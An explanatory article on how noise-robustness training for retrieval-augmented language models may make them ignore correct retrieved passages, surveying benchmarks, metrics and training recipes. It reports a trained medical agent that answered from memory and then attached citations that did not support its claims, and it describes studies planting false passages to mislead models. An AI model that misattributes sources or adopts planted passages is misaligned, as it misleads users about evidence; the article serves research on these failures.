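# When robustness training teaches language models to ignore correct retrieved passages

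## What should a model do when a retrieved passage contradicts what it remembers?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches passages that seem relevant to a question, software puts them in a language model's prompt, and the model then writes its answer. Chatbots that search the web work this way. During training, the model also stores many facts in its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so it can often answer without a passage. Its parametric memory is what it can answer from the weights alone, and its closed-book answer is the answer it gives when it sees only the question.

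A model's parametric memory goes out of date and covers obscure subjects poorly. *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat and colleagues, 2022) points out that retraining a large model whenever a fact changes costs too much. Even with ample money, it is hard to change one fact without affecting others. Putting the new fact in the prompt is far cheaper, but it helps only if the model uses that fact.

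Search systems also return bad passages. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) give the example of a question about who plays Jason on the American soap opera *General Hospital*. Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, answered correctly on its own but incorrectly when the prompt included a search result about an actor named Jason who played a different character. To address this, they fine-tuned the model, which means they trained it further on a small set of examples. Each example paired a question with the top search result, a low-ranked result or a passage retrieved for a different question, with equal probability, and the target was always the correct answer. After training on a thousand examples, the model did as well with random passages as a model fine-tuned without any passages.

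Noise-robustness training, in its basic form, fine-tunes a model on examples that include irrelevant or false passages so that it learns not to be misled by them. Versions of this method are still appearing. *Lost in the Noise* (2026), for example, offers a training set whose distractors include random documents, unrelated chat logs, and "hard negatives", which are passages that look useful but are not.

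After training on many examples in which the passage should be ignored, a model may overcorrect, rejecting correct passages too and answering from a memory that is wrong. Retrieval is meant to supply facts that are newer than the model or missing from it, and those are also the facts most likely to look wrong when compared with the model's memory.

### Six cases

The best answer depends on whether the passage is correct, false or irrelevant, and on whether the closed-book answer is right. "Irrelevant" has a strict meaning in this literature. Li and colleagues count a passage as relevant only if it logically entails an answer, so even a passage about the right topic and the right people is irrelevant if it doesn't entail one. A gold passage is one from which the correct answer can be derived. A counterfactual passage is one that someone has edited or written to state a false answer. A knowledge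 conflict occurs when the passage implies one answer and parametric memory gives another.

| Passage | Closed-book answer is right | Closed-book answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (gold) | Give that answer; the two sources agree | Give the passage's answer. **Overcorrection occurs here**, when the model keeps its own |
| False (in tests, counterfactual) | Keep the closed-book answer. The opposite error occurs here, when the model adopts the false one | Neither source has the truth; abstain or express doubt |
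| Irrelevant | Answer from memory | Abstain, though some researchers want the closed-book answer anyway |

The table uses truth as the standard, as does *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The paper calls its goal "situated faithfulness", meaning that the model should answer correctly whether or not its passage is correct. The score is the average of accuracy with true passages and accuracy with false ones. False passages cannot help a model with questions it could not already answer, so its accuracy with them cannot exceed its closed-book accuracy. A model that knows 60% of the answers can reach at most 60% with false passages, and at most 80% overall if it answers every question correctly with true ones.

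*KnowPO* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a training method for RAG models, gives an example that covers most of these cells. Asked who the Democratic candidate is in the 2024 US presidential election, the model answers from memory with Joe Biden, which was a fair answer until he withdrew on July 21. One passage reports the withdrawal, names Kamala Harris as the presumed nominee and lists possible running mates, including Senator Mark Kelly. The passage correctly contradicts the model's memory, so the model should answer "Harris". If it answers "Biden" because of noise-robustness training, it has overcorrected. It could also fail by taking a name from the wrong part of the passage and answering "Mark Kelly".

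Another passage describes 1968, when Lyndon Johnson dropped out and Hubert Humphrey became the nominee. It concerns the same party and the same kind of event but does not answer the question. Answering "Humphrey" is the mistake that noise-robustness training is meant to prevent. Zhang and colleagues list "Biden" as the ideal answer for this passage, which matches the model's memory but is false. If truth were the only concern, it would be better for the model to reply that it cannot tell.

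For the false-passage row, suppose someone edits the report of the withdrawal so that Pete Buttigieg becomes the nominee. A newer model, whose closed-book answer is "Harris", should stay with that answer. The older model's memory and passage are both wrong, so the best it can do is decline. With either of the unedited passages, the newer model should answer "Harris".

The problem is hard because nothing marks whether the model's memory or the passage is correct. A model that remembers Biden and reads Harris faces the same kind of conflict as one that remembers Harris and reads Buttigieg. It has to use other cues, such as how plausible the passage is or how confident it is in its own answer. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, found that both matter. They altered documents by varying degrees and recorded when models adopted the altered answers. When asked for the maximum daily dose of the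 drug olanzapine for agitation, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It switched to 30 mg, the correct figure, when given the original reference document, and to 45 mg when the document was changed to say 45. When the document said 300 mg, the model went back to 20.

It makes sense for a model to distrust implausible claims when the errors in retrieved documents are wildly implausible. But the same habit can lead it to reject correct passages about surprising events, such as a sitting president's withdrawal from the race in the summer of an election year.

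Ordinary models make the opposite error, trusting a false passage over a correct memory, much more often. The six models that Wu and colleagues tested took the document's false answer in 31% to 63% of cases where only their memory was right, and kept their own answer in 4% to 7% of cases where only the document was right. Newer models are still easy to mislead. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave five models false passages about events from before their training cutoffs and told them to settle conflicts by the answer they believed correct. The models adopted the planted answer between 34% of the time (OpenAI's o4-mini) and 82% (GPT-4.1-Mini). These error rates explain why people train models to resist bad passages. They are weak evidence about overcorrection, because both studies tested general-purpose models without additional noise-robustness training.

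### Truth, adherence and noise resistance

Three goals are easy to confuse: answering truthfully, following the passage, and resisting noise. Researchers measure the second as context adherence, the rate at which a model gives the answer its passage implies when it remembers a different one. Resisting noise means not being swayed by irrelevant passages. When the passage says Harris and the model remembers Biden, the truthful answer is also the one the passage implies, so a gain in truthfulness looks like a gain in adherence, and vice versa. When the passage is false, following it means giving a false answer.

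The same test documents can be scored in opposite ways. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a benchmark called RGB that includes documents with planted errors. The prompt warns the model that documents may be wrong, and the model passes if it reports the error. Zhang and colleagues borrowed these documents but counted the planted answer as a success. The scoring differs because Chen and colleagues were testing whether a model can catch falsehoods, while Zhang and colleagues were testing whether a passage can override memory. Planted falsehoods are convenient for the second test because the model is unlikely to have memorized them. Li and colleagues likewise train models to give the answer in the passage. In one of their examples, an altered passage puts David Gilmour and Roger Waters in the Rolling Stones, and the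 desired output is "The Rolling Stones". Whether passages should always override memory is disputed, but a high adherence score on counterfactual passages is not evidence of truthfulness.

Noise resistance has no single meaning either. If the model has Biden in memory and the Humphrey passage in its prompt, Li and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, would train it to give its closed-book answer, "Biden". Chen and colleagues would have it refuse for lack of information. Yoran and colleagues would train it to give the true answer, "Harris", although the passage does not contain it and the model does not know it. *Where Does Robustness Live?* (2026) similarly criticizes current training methods for using a single objective for wholly irrelevant and partly relevant passages, which leaves the tension between abstaining and extracting an answer unresolved.

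A test made up only of false documents can therefore hide overcorrection completely. Wu and colleagues observe that a model could excel on such a test by ignoring every document. The same model would fail every question in the overcorrection cell.

Lai and Huang also tried a prompt that told models to check the passage's reliability, then either answer from it or abstain. When the passages were true, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on events from before its cutoff fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, and nearly all of the lost answers were abstentions. These abstentions are a serious failure to use good evidence, but they don't count as overcorrection because the model did not replace the passage's answer with its own.

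Sometimes the user's task determines which source the model should use. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tests the same conflicts across different tasks, with instructions to do some from the passage alone and others from memory alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did worse on both kinds of task when the passage contradicted its memory. On the memory-only tasks, its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory and 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it. On the passage-only tasks, it scored about 31 points lower with passages that implausibly contradicted its memory than with passages that agreed.

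### Names for the failure

"Overcorrection" is a descriptive label, not an established term. Zhang and colleagues call it "contextual ignorance" when a model disregards a useful passage, and "contextual overinclusion" when it picks up a stray name such as Humphrey's. Li and colleagues say a model has low "controllability" if it holds to its memory against a relevant passage. The oldest names come from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They swapped names in passages, so that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, for example, and found that models still answered "Germany". They called this behaviour "memorization" and the resulting brittleness to changing information "overstability". Wu and colleagues call the behaviour "prior bias".

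All of these terms describe what a model does, but "overcorrection" also specifies the cause, which is training to withstand bad passages. A single stale answer therefore can't establish overcorrection.

Current models that search the web can easily repeat outdated facts for reasons other than robustness training. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training cutoffs. With search switched on, the models answered 85.8% to 95.4% of plain questions correctly. In one outdated answer, from a test dated August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna confirmed that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over. It had run one search and opened none of the 18 results. Many of the errors occurred because the model hadn't read the right page. On 50 claims about sport, Google's gemma-4-31b endorsed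 the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the right page itself, and never when the page was already in its prompt. The smaller qwen3-8b still endorsed 8 of 49 outdated claims with the right page in its prompt. Nothing in the study traces those eight errors to noise-robustness training, although they look like overcorrection.

*Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post by jefftk (2026), describes a milder version in the reasoning text of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Asked who leads the Department of War, the model retrieved accurate news from 2026 and wrote that this "screams alternate reality or satire". It still gave the right answer, as it nearly always did.

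Models may have trouble with changeable facts in general. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports that passages were less likely to change a model's answer about facts that change regularly than about facts that never change, which is the opposite of what a user of retrieval would want. Most experiments on knowledge conflict use artificial passages, and Augenstein also reports that these exaggerate how often models reject what they retrieve.

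## How can one tell that a model ignores correct passages?

When a model answers correctly with a gold passage in its prompt, the answer could have come from the passage or from memory. To tell which, a tester needs cases where the two give different answers. Natural cases take work to find, so most researchers have made their own by editing passages.

### Swapping the answer in the passage

Longpre and colleagues automated the standard method, entity substitution. It starts with a passage and a question whose answer is a person, place, organization, date or number. Testers give the model both and keep the question only if the model answers it correctly. They then replace every mention of the answer in the passage with another name of the same kind, drawn at random from the dataset's other answers, and ask the question again. Suppose the original passage says the United States declared war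 on Germany, and the edited one says Taiwan. A model that answers "Taiwan" has used the passage. One that still answers "Germany" has used its memory, because the edited passage no longer mentions Germany. Sometimes a model gives a third answer.

The memorization ratio reduces the results to one number:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of edited passages on which the model gives the original, remembered answer, and $p_s$ is the share on which it gives the substituted one. Suppose a model reads 100 edited passages and gives the remembered answer 20 times, the substituted answer 50 times and something else 30 times. Its ratio is 20/(20 + 50), or about 29%.

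Longpre and colleagues measured similar values for T5, a Google language model they fine-tuned on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. The ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training set and 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training. It was only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared there. Much of the memory that competed with the passages therefore came from the fine-tuning.

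The ratio leaves out answers that match neither the model's memory nor the passage, so it can mislead. If the model in the invented example gave the substituted answer only 20 times and something else 60 times, its ratio would rise to 50%, even though it used its memory no more often than before. A low ratio can also hide failures. Longpre and colleagues tested a model that can only copy words from the passage, so its ratio was close to zero. Yet it gave neither answer on at least 15% of the edited passages, although it had answered all of these questions correctly before the edit.

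Some third answers are scoring errors. When Longpre and colleagues replaced an answer with another name for the same thing, so that nothing conflicted, T5 still gave a third answer at least 15% of the time. Of the 40 such answers they examined, 40% were variants of the original answer that their exact-match scoring had rejected. Careful researchers report the shares of original, substituted and third answers, and check what the third answers contain.

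Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, object that the ratio sums up a whole model in one number and covers only passages chosen to contradict its memory. They propose a persuasion score, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers with and without the passage:

$$\psi(c, q) = \sum_a p(a \mid c, q)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid c, q)}{p(a \mid q)}$$

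In this formula $c$ is the passage, $q$ is the question and $a$ runs over the possible answers. The score is zero if the passage changes nothing, and it grows as the probabilities shift, even if the most likely answer stays the same. It could therefore reveal that training has made a model less responsive to passages before any answers change. But the score doesn't show which way the probabilities shifted, so a passage that made the model more confident in its original answer would also score above zero. The validation results were also mixed. Passages whose answers the model adopted had reliably higher scores on 59% of topics for open questions, but on only 34% for yes-or-no questions.

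### Measuring both sides

A model can get a low memorization ratio by copying from whatever it reads, so some researchers report both how often it follows relevant passages and how often it ignores irrelevant ones.

Li and colleagues call these controllability and robustness. To measure controllability, they use counterfactual passages and only questions that all five of their original models answered correctly without a passage, so the passages very likely conflict with the models' memory. The model passes if its output contains more than 80% of the words in the passage's answer, not counting words such as "the". For an answer of five words or fewer, this means every word. To measure robustness, they use passages that human annotators had marked as unable to answer the question. The model passes if less than half of the words in its answer appear in the passage.

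Neither threshold checks whether an answer is true. One of Li and colleagues' examples asks how British art survived in Normandy, but the passage describes Norman art in Britain, which survives as stonework and metalwork. A model that answers "stonework or metalwork" fails. Their model answered "In museums", which passes, correct or not, because its words are not in the passage. The word count can also be too generous in the controllability test. "Pink Floyd, although the passage names the Rolling Stones" would pass because it contains all the required words, even though it contradicts the passage.

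Zhang and colleagues define the second rate more strictly. Their adherence rate, $R_{Ad}$, is the same as context adherence. Their robustness rate, $R_{Ro}$, is the share of questions with only irrelevant passages on which the model repeats its closed-book answer, so any other answer counts as a failure. They also make the reading harder by putting four shuffled passages in each prompt. In a conflict prompt, only one of the four contains an answer.

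Both rates are needed to see trade-offs between them. Baichuan2-7B-Chat, an open Chinese model, had an adherence rate of 43.5% and a robustness rate of 9.8% on questions from the same source as the training data. When Zhang and colleagues used a prompt designed to make it follow the passages, adherence rose to 53.7% and robustness fell to 8.6%. Overcorrection should instead raise robustness and lower adherence.

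Even that pattern would not prove that a model ignores correct passages, because a drop in adherence could mean that the model has become better at rejecting false answers. Some of Zhang and colleagues' conflict passages contain the true answer, and others contain an answer invented by OpenAI's GPT-4. On two of their three general test sets, every conflicting answer is false.

### What average accuracy hides

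Many evaluations report only average accuracy, which overcorrection may barely affect. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 gold passages agree with the model's memory and 100 contradict it. Before noise-robustness training, the model answers 95% of the questions in each group correctly. Afterwards, it answers 97% correctly when the passage agrees with its memory, but only 60% when the passage contradicts it. Average accuracy falls only from 95% to 93.3%.

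| Correct answers (invented numbers) | Passage agrees with memory (900) | Passage contradicts memory (100) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 855 (95%) | 95 (95%) | 950 (95%) |
| After training | 873 (97%) | 60 (60%) | 933 (93.3%) |

The average falls by 1.7 points, which a developer might accept in exchange for better resistance to noise. But errors on the contradicting passages rise from 5 to 40, and the model most needed retrieval for those questions. If only 50 of the 1,000 passages contradicted the model's memory, the same changes would raise the average from 95% to 95.2%. A standard set of questions will contain fewer conflicts for a model that already knows more, which makes overcorrection easier to miss.

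### The objection that edited passages are false

Analyzing the conflict cases separately solves this problem, but if the conflicts come from entity substitution, the passages are false. A model that still answers "Germany" when the altered passage names something else is right, and rejecting such a passage may be reasonable.

One of Longpre and colleagues' own experiments supports this objection. They replaced the answers in passages with names of a different kind, so that, for example, the United Nations guards the gates of heaven instead of Saint Peter. When they replaced a date or a number with text, T5 gave its original answer at least 83% of the time on questions from its training set or similar to them. They concede that a model "may have good reason to doubt" such a passage, but the memorization ratio still counts this doubt as a failure to read.

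Ordinary substitutions are less absurd, but they can still be noticeable. Human graders judged the name grammatical in 84% of these passages, 98% of the original passages, and 16% of passages with a name of the wrong kind. The rest of the passage also still describes the original person or place. If noise-robustness training raises a model's memorization ratio on edited passages, the model may just have learned to spot bad passages, which was the purpose of the training.

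Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* by leaving the passages unaltered and looking for questions that the model answered wrongly from memory. They took about 58,000 questions from six datasets and recorded each model's closed-book answers. They then discarded the questions the model had answered correctly, along with those where its wrong answer did not contradict the passage, for example because it was too broad. They asked the remaining questions again with the real passage in the prompt. In one example, the model answered from memory that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, while the passage correctly gives cholera.

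The models rarely kept their wrong answers. Llama2-7B did so in 1.6% of cases on average, Mixtral-8x7B in 2.2% and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 3.5%. The highest rate was 12.0%, for GPT-3.5 Turbo on TriviaQA. The three models switched to the correct answer in 77% to 81% of cases. In most of the others, they gave a new answer that the scoring marked as wrong. Kortukov and colleagues checked 100 of these new answers by hand and found that 42 only had the wrong format and 23 were correct, so many were not reading failures. From these averages, Llama2-7B's memorization ratio would be about 2%.

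This is good evidence that ordinary models of that generation rarely ignored a real passage that corrected them. But the prompts probably helped, because Kortukov and colleagues chose the wording that gave the highest accuracy, and on four of the six datasets that wording included an instruction to extract the answer directly from the passage. A product whose prompt lacks such an instruction might do worse.

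Their results also show that less careful scoring can inflate the share of retained answers. When they skipped the filtering and used exact match, that share rose from 1.4% to 7.3% for Llama2-7B on Natural Questions. In many of the extra cases, the model had been right all along but had written "three" where the answer key had "3".

Tests with real passages showed that a model can keep a wrong answer from its training when the passage also mentions that answer. For example, one passage reports that Coldplay headlined the Super Bowl 50 halftime show, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. The model's answer from training was Beyoncé, and it didn't change after the passage was added. Depending on the dataset, the passage contained the answer from training in 32% to 88% of the cases where Llama2-7B failed to update, but in only 5% to 28% of all conflict cases. Adding the wrong answer to the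 prompt under the label "Unrelated text" raised the failure rate on Natural Questions from 1.4% to 12.5%. Entity substitution cannot produce this error because it deletes every mention of the old answer, but news about a change often names what it replaces, as the report of Biden's withdrawal does.

The share of conflicts in the illustration above is also realistic. On TriviaQA and on SearchQA, another set of trivia questions, the passage contradicted GPT-3.5 Turbo's memory on about 10% of questions.

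### The same conflict in different set-ups

The choice of passages, models and prompts can change the result by far more than the effect a tester hopes to measure. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), Longpre and colleagues found that models ignored the passage about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models updated their answers about 96% of the time. The 47% figure is a rough summary. Longpre and colleagues emphasize rates of up to 20% for a model trained on Natural Questions and up to 75% for one trained on questions about news articles.

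Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to the quality of the passages. Entity substitution leaves a passage that does not quite fit its new answer, while Xie and colleagues had a language model write fluent false passages. One of these names Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites the French government's website.

The explanation is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata did not test it by giving the same models both kinds of passage. The models also differed. Longpre and colleagues had fine-tuned theirs on retrieved passages, some of them poor, which may have taught the models to rely on memory. Kortukov and colleagues also mention a study that applied entity substitution to OpenAI's GPT-3 family and found fewer retained answers than Longpre and colleagues did. Awkward passages are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

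In Jeripity Venkata's own experiments, five recent models answered 450 factual questions, each with one false sentence in the prompt, such as a sentence naming the wrong director of a film. The set-up made a large difference:

| How the false sentence appeared | Share of answers that followed it |
|---|---|
| Alone, before the question | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 99.1%; GPT-5.5: 98.4% |
| After the model had given its own answer in an earlier turn | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 85.1%; GPT-5.5: 84.0% |
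| With an instruction to use the model's own knowledge (100 of the questions) | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 7.6%; GPT-5.5: 6.1% |

The instruction worked less well on the open models. Llama 4 Maverick still followed the false sentence 50.6% of the time, and DeepSeek V3 70.8%. Since every sentence was false, none of these figures measures overcorrection. But they do show that comparing two models is unreliable if their prompts differ. A developer who fine-tuned a model and also reworded its prompt could easily mistake the effect of the wording for that of the training.

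In *RAG-Stress* (October 2026), Zhou, Chen and colleagues controlled the prompts much more tightly. For each question, they took a passage that supports the right answer and changed one assertion so that the passage supported a particular wrong answer. They then varied where in the passage the answer appeared (beginning, middle or end) and which source the instructions favoured. The "strict" instruction told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken. The "soft" one told it to prefer its own knowledge if the documents conflicted with well-known facts.

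Their main measure, the misleading rate, is how often a model switches to the planted answer on questions it answered correctly without a passage. Unrelated mistakes do not raise the rate. In one case, Llama-3-8B answered "Tomb Raider" without a passage. With the edited passage, it kept that answer under the soft instruction and switched to "Uncharted" under the strict one.

Across fifteen systems, the strict instruction raised the average misleading rate by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset. On TriviaQA, the average rate for seven models available through an API, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, was about 22% under the strict instruction and 10% under the soft one. For four search agents trained with reinforcement learning, it was about 48% under the strict instruction and 38% under the soft one. With unedited passages, the choice of instruction changed the API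 models' average accuracy by only 0.1 points, so a test with only correct passages would not have revealed the difference.

The position of the planted answer mattered less, though on average models were misled most often when it came at the end of the passage. In a follow-up with two models, Zhou and colleagues could confirm this effect of end placement only for the strict instruction.

The misleading rate measures the opposite error to overcorrection. In a separate audit of 500 questions on two smaller models, Zhou and colleagues included the case relevant to overcorrection, where the closed-book answer is wrong and the passage is correct. The strict instruction made the models abandon correct answers for planted ones more often, by 14.0 points in one model and 9.7 in the other. It did not clearly help them recover from wrong answers, as the confidence intervals for that change included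 zero. If noise-robustness training causes overcorrection, it should lower this recovery rate, but the audit cannot test this because Zhou and colleagues varied the instructions and not the training.

### What a sound test needs

A sound test of overcorrection compares the same model before and after noise-robustness training, using passages that are true and contradict its memory. In practice, this involves several precautions:

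- The test questions should be ones that the model gets wrong without a passage both before and after training, because fine-tuning can change what it remembers.
- The prompt, passages and scoring must stay the same. Testers should count remembered answers, the passage's answers and everything else separately, so that an abstention does not pass for stubbornness.
- A second copy of the model should get the same amount of fine-tuning with gold passages only. The difference between the two copies then shows the effect of the bad passages, and the comparison with the original model shows whether anything was lost.
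- Both copies should also face false and irrelevant passages, to show what the training gained.

The test also has to be large. If a model keeps its wrong answer in 2% of conflict cases before training and 4% after, testers need roughly 1,100 conflict cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, treating the two runs as independent samples. If one question in ten produces a conflict, they need about 11,000 questions.

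Kortukov and colleagues came close to this design when they fine-tuned Llama2-7B and repeated their experiment, but they trained it on ordinary question-answering data rather than deliberately bad passages, and they had no second copy for comparison. The average share of retained wrong answers fell from 1.6% to 1.2%. The share rose on only one of the six datasets, TriviaQA, from 3.4% to 4.4%. Li and colleagues point out that many TriviaQA passages contain the answer without supporting it, so this training data may have been noisier than the rest. A one-point rise on one dataset is weak evidence of overcorrection.

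## How could training against bad passages teach a model to ignore good ones?

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the target answer more probable given the prompt. If the model can both find the answer in the passage and recall it from memory, training rewards the two equally. Noise-robustness training adds examples in which the passage doesn't help. If the target is still the true answer, training can reward only recall in those examples. Whether this makes the model worse at using good passages depends on the kind of bad passages and the target answers used in training.

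### Two early recipes

In 2023, Yoran and colleagues trained models on a mix of top search results, low-ranked passages and unrelated passages, always with the true answer as the target. To see what the bad passages contributed, they also trained one copy of Llama-2-13B without passages and another with top results only. This is close to the control needed for a sound test of overcorrection. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, averaged over three training runs.

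| Passage in the test | Trained without passages | Trained on top results only | Trained on the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top search result | 42.8 | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| Low-ranked result | 37.0 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| Passage for another question | 31.1 | 31.4 | 33.8 |

Training on the mix scored 2.4 points higher than training on top results alone when the test passage belonged to another question, and 0.6 points lower when it was the top result. That loss is no larger than the variation between runs, and on two datasets of multi-step questions the mix did slightly better with top results too. The averages therefore show no sign of overcorrection. But Yoran and colleagues did not score conflicts separately, so they could have missed a loss there.

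They also dropped training questions that a much larger model, OpenAI's code-davinci-002, could not answer from memory. They did this to avoid teaching their model to hallucinate, since training it to give an answer that is in neither the passage nor its memory rewards guessing. But the remaining questions are about better-known facts, which the smaller model is also more likely to remember, so training more often rewards it for answering from memory.

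*Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (Fang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduces Retrieval-augmented Adaptive Adversarial Training (RAAT), a method that concentrates on whichever type of noise the model handles worst. Each question comes in four versions. One has only a gold passage, and the other three each add a second passage that is either off topic, on topic but without the answer, or counterfactual. The counterfactual passage is one of the question's gold passages with a wrong answer swapped in.

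For each version, the software computes a loss, which is high when the model finds the words of the correct answer improbable. Training then tries to reduce the largest of the four losses, $\mathcal{L}_{\max}$, plus a penalty on the gap between the largest and the smallest:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ada}} = \mathcal{L}_{\max} + 0.1\,(\mathcal{L}_{\max} - \mathcal{L}_{\min})^2$$

Researchers call this min-max training, because it minimizes a maximum. A small classifier attached to the model also has to recognize, from the model's internal state, which of the four versions is in the prompt. Its error, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$, enters the total:

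$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RAAT}} = 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ada}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$$

Suppose the losses are 0.4 with the gold passage alone, 0.5 with an off-topic passage added, 0.9 with an on-topic one and 1.4 with a counterfactual one. The largest loss is 1.4 and the gap between the largest and smallest is 1.0, so $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ada}}$ is 1.4 + 0.1 × 1.0² = 1.5, and the update mainly reduces the loss on the counterfactual version. Fang and colleagues counted the versions their training selected and found that most were on-topic or counterfactual. Although one version in four is clean, the updates therefore reflect heavier noise than that proportion suggests.

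A model can reduce the gap penalty by doing better on the hardest version or by doing worse on the easiest, which will usually be the one with only the gold passage. A model that ignored passages altogether would have no gap, since its four losses would be identical. The main term discourages this when the model's memory is wrong, because ignoring the passages then makes the largest loss high, but nothing in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ada}}$ discourages it when memory is right.

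Fang and colleagues saw no such harm in their own tests. Llama-2-7B trained with RAAT answered 83.1% of questions correctly with only the gold passage and 82.1% with a counterfactual passage added. A copy trained on gold passages alone reached 74.0% and 65.4%. Most of the improvement came from training on all four versions of every question, which gave 80.2% and 79.2% without RAAT's special loss. They also tried the recipe of Yoran and colleagues. The model trained that way scored 73.8% and 68.4%, so it gained some resistance to false passages and lost almost no accuracy on gold ones.

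RAAT is milder than it sounds because the gold passage is always in the prompt. When one passage names Germany and the other Taiwan, the model can use its memory to choose between them and still give an answer from the prompt. Choosing at random would be right half the time, so the 82.1% means that the model used some clue, which could be memory or the awkwardness of the edited passage. Using memory only to settle conflicts does no harm when all the passages agree on a correct answer.

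The results did not carry over well to a newer model. In *Revisiting Robust RAG*, Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B in several ways and tested it with ordinary search results on four datasets. RAAT averaged 44.3%, while training on the top search result averaged 49.2%. On Llama-2-7B, RAAT trailed by about a point. Ding and colleagues suggest that the extra constraints may interfere with learning from clean, relevant passages. This explanation would fit the argument about the gap penalty, but they did not test it.

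### Which answer should the training ask for?

Training recipes also differ in their target answer when no passage helps. In the earlier example, the model remembers Biden as the Democratic candidate in 2024, and its prompt contains only the passage about Humphrey and 1968.

| Target answer | In the example | What earns credit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | "Harris" | Having the fact in memory | The model learns that reading matters less |
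| The closed-book answer | "Biden" | Noticing that the passage does not settle the question | The model repeats old errors, and a wrongly sorted passage teaches it to reject good evidence |
| A refusal | "The passage doesn't say" | Noticing the same thing and leaving memory unused | The model withholds answers it knows |

Nobody can work out "Harris" from a passage about 1968, so training can make that answer more probable only by storing the fact in the weights or, if the model already knows it, by strengthening recall despite the passage. Either way, training rewards the model for recalling an answer rather than reading the passage. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained to give the true answer when the passage does not entail it becomes more likely to ignore even relevant passages. They attribute much of this effect to examples in which the passage is unrelated to the answer and the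 model did not already know the answer.

Some developers want the model to memorize. Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *RAFT*, train models to answer questions about a fixed collection of documents, such as a company's files or the manual for a software library. In part of their training set, they remove the gold document, leave only distractors and keep the true answer as the target. They describe this as "compelling the model to memorize answers instead of deriving them from the context". The best share of training questions with a gold document ranged from 40% to 100% across datasets. Memorizing helps here because the test questions concern the same documents as the training questions, but it would hurt accuracy if someone later revised those documents.

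The target answers in *RAFT* also include reasoning that quotes the gold document word for word. The paper describes using the same target when that document is missing. Taken literally, this would train the model to quote a document it has not been given.

Current search agents can learn something similar from reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a medical agent with a score that depended only on the final answer. Its accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of its claims that had no citation, or cited a source that did not support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. They attribute this to the agent answering from memory and filling in the citations afterwards. In their example, an agent might recommend the right heart drug but say it reduces events by 38%, when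 the trial it cites found 14%.

Chen, Zhang and Cai then withheld credit for a correct answer unless the cited sources supported every claim, and added smaller rewards for good searching. Unsupported claims fell to 4.7% and accuracy stayed at 75.1%. The first result shows that rewarding only the final answer can make what a model writes depend less on what it retrieves, but it is not overcorrection as defined here, because they had not added bad passages on purpose. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a related habit in an agent trained on final answers, which often searched again without reasoning about the documents it had just received.

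Other training recipes encourage the model to read the passages. *Where Does Robustness Live?* describes one that has the model write out how it gets from a noisy set of passages to the answer, and another that trains the model to cite only valid evidence.

Training a model to give its closed-book answer changes the model less than training it to give the true answer. The model already gives the closed-book answer without the passage, so it has no new fact to store, and training mainly changes how it reacts to the passage. But if a developer's software marks a good passage as irrelevant, the example trains the model to reject good evidence in favour of memory.

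Sorting good passages from bad ones is hard to automate. Yoran and colleagues tried a method that involved no training on passages. A small separate model judged whether the passage supported the answer, and if it did not, the system used the closed-book answer instead. On 2WikiMQA, a set of multi-step questions, this filter raised the score with random passages from 27.0 to 32.0. With top search results, it lowered the score from 56.0 to 39.9 because it rejected so many useful passages. They inspected cases in which a rejected passage had led to the right answer and found that the small model had misjudged about half of them. In at least a third of the rest, the language model's output was correct but the passage did not directly entail it.

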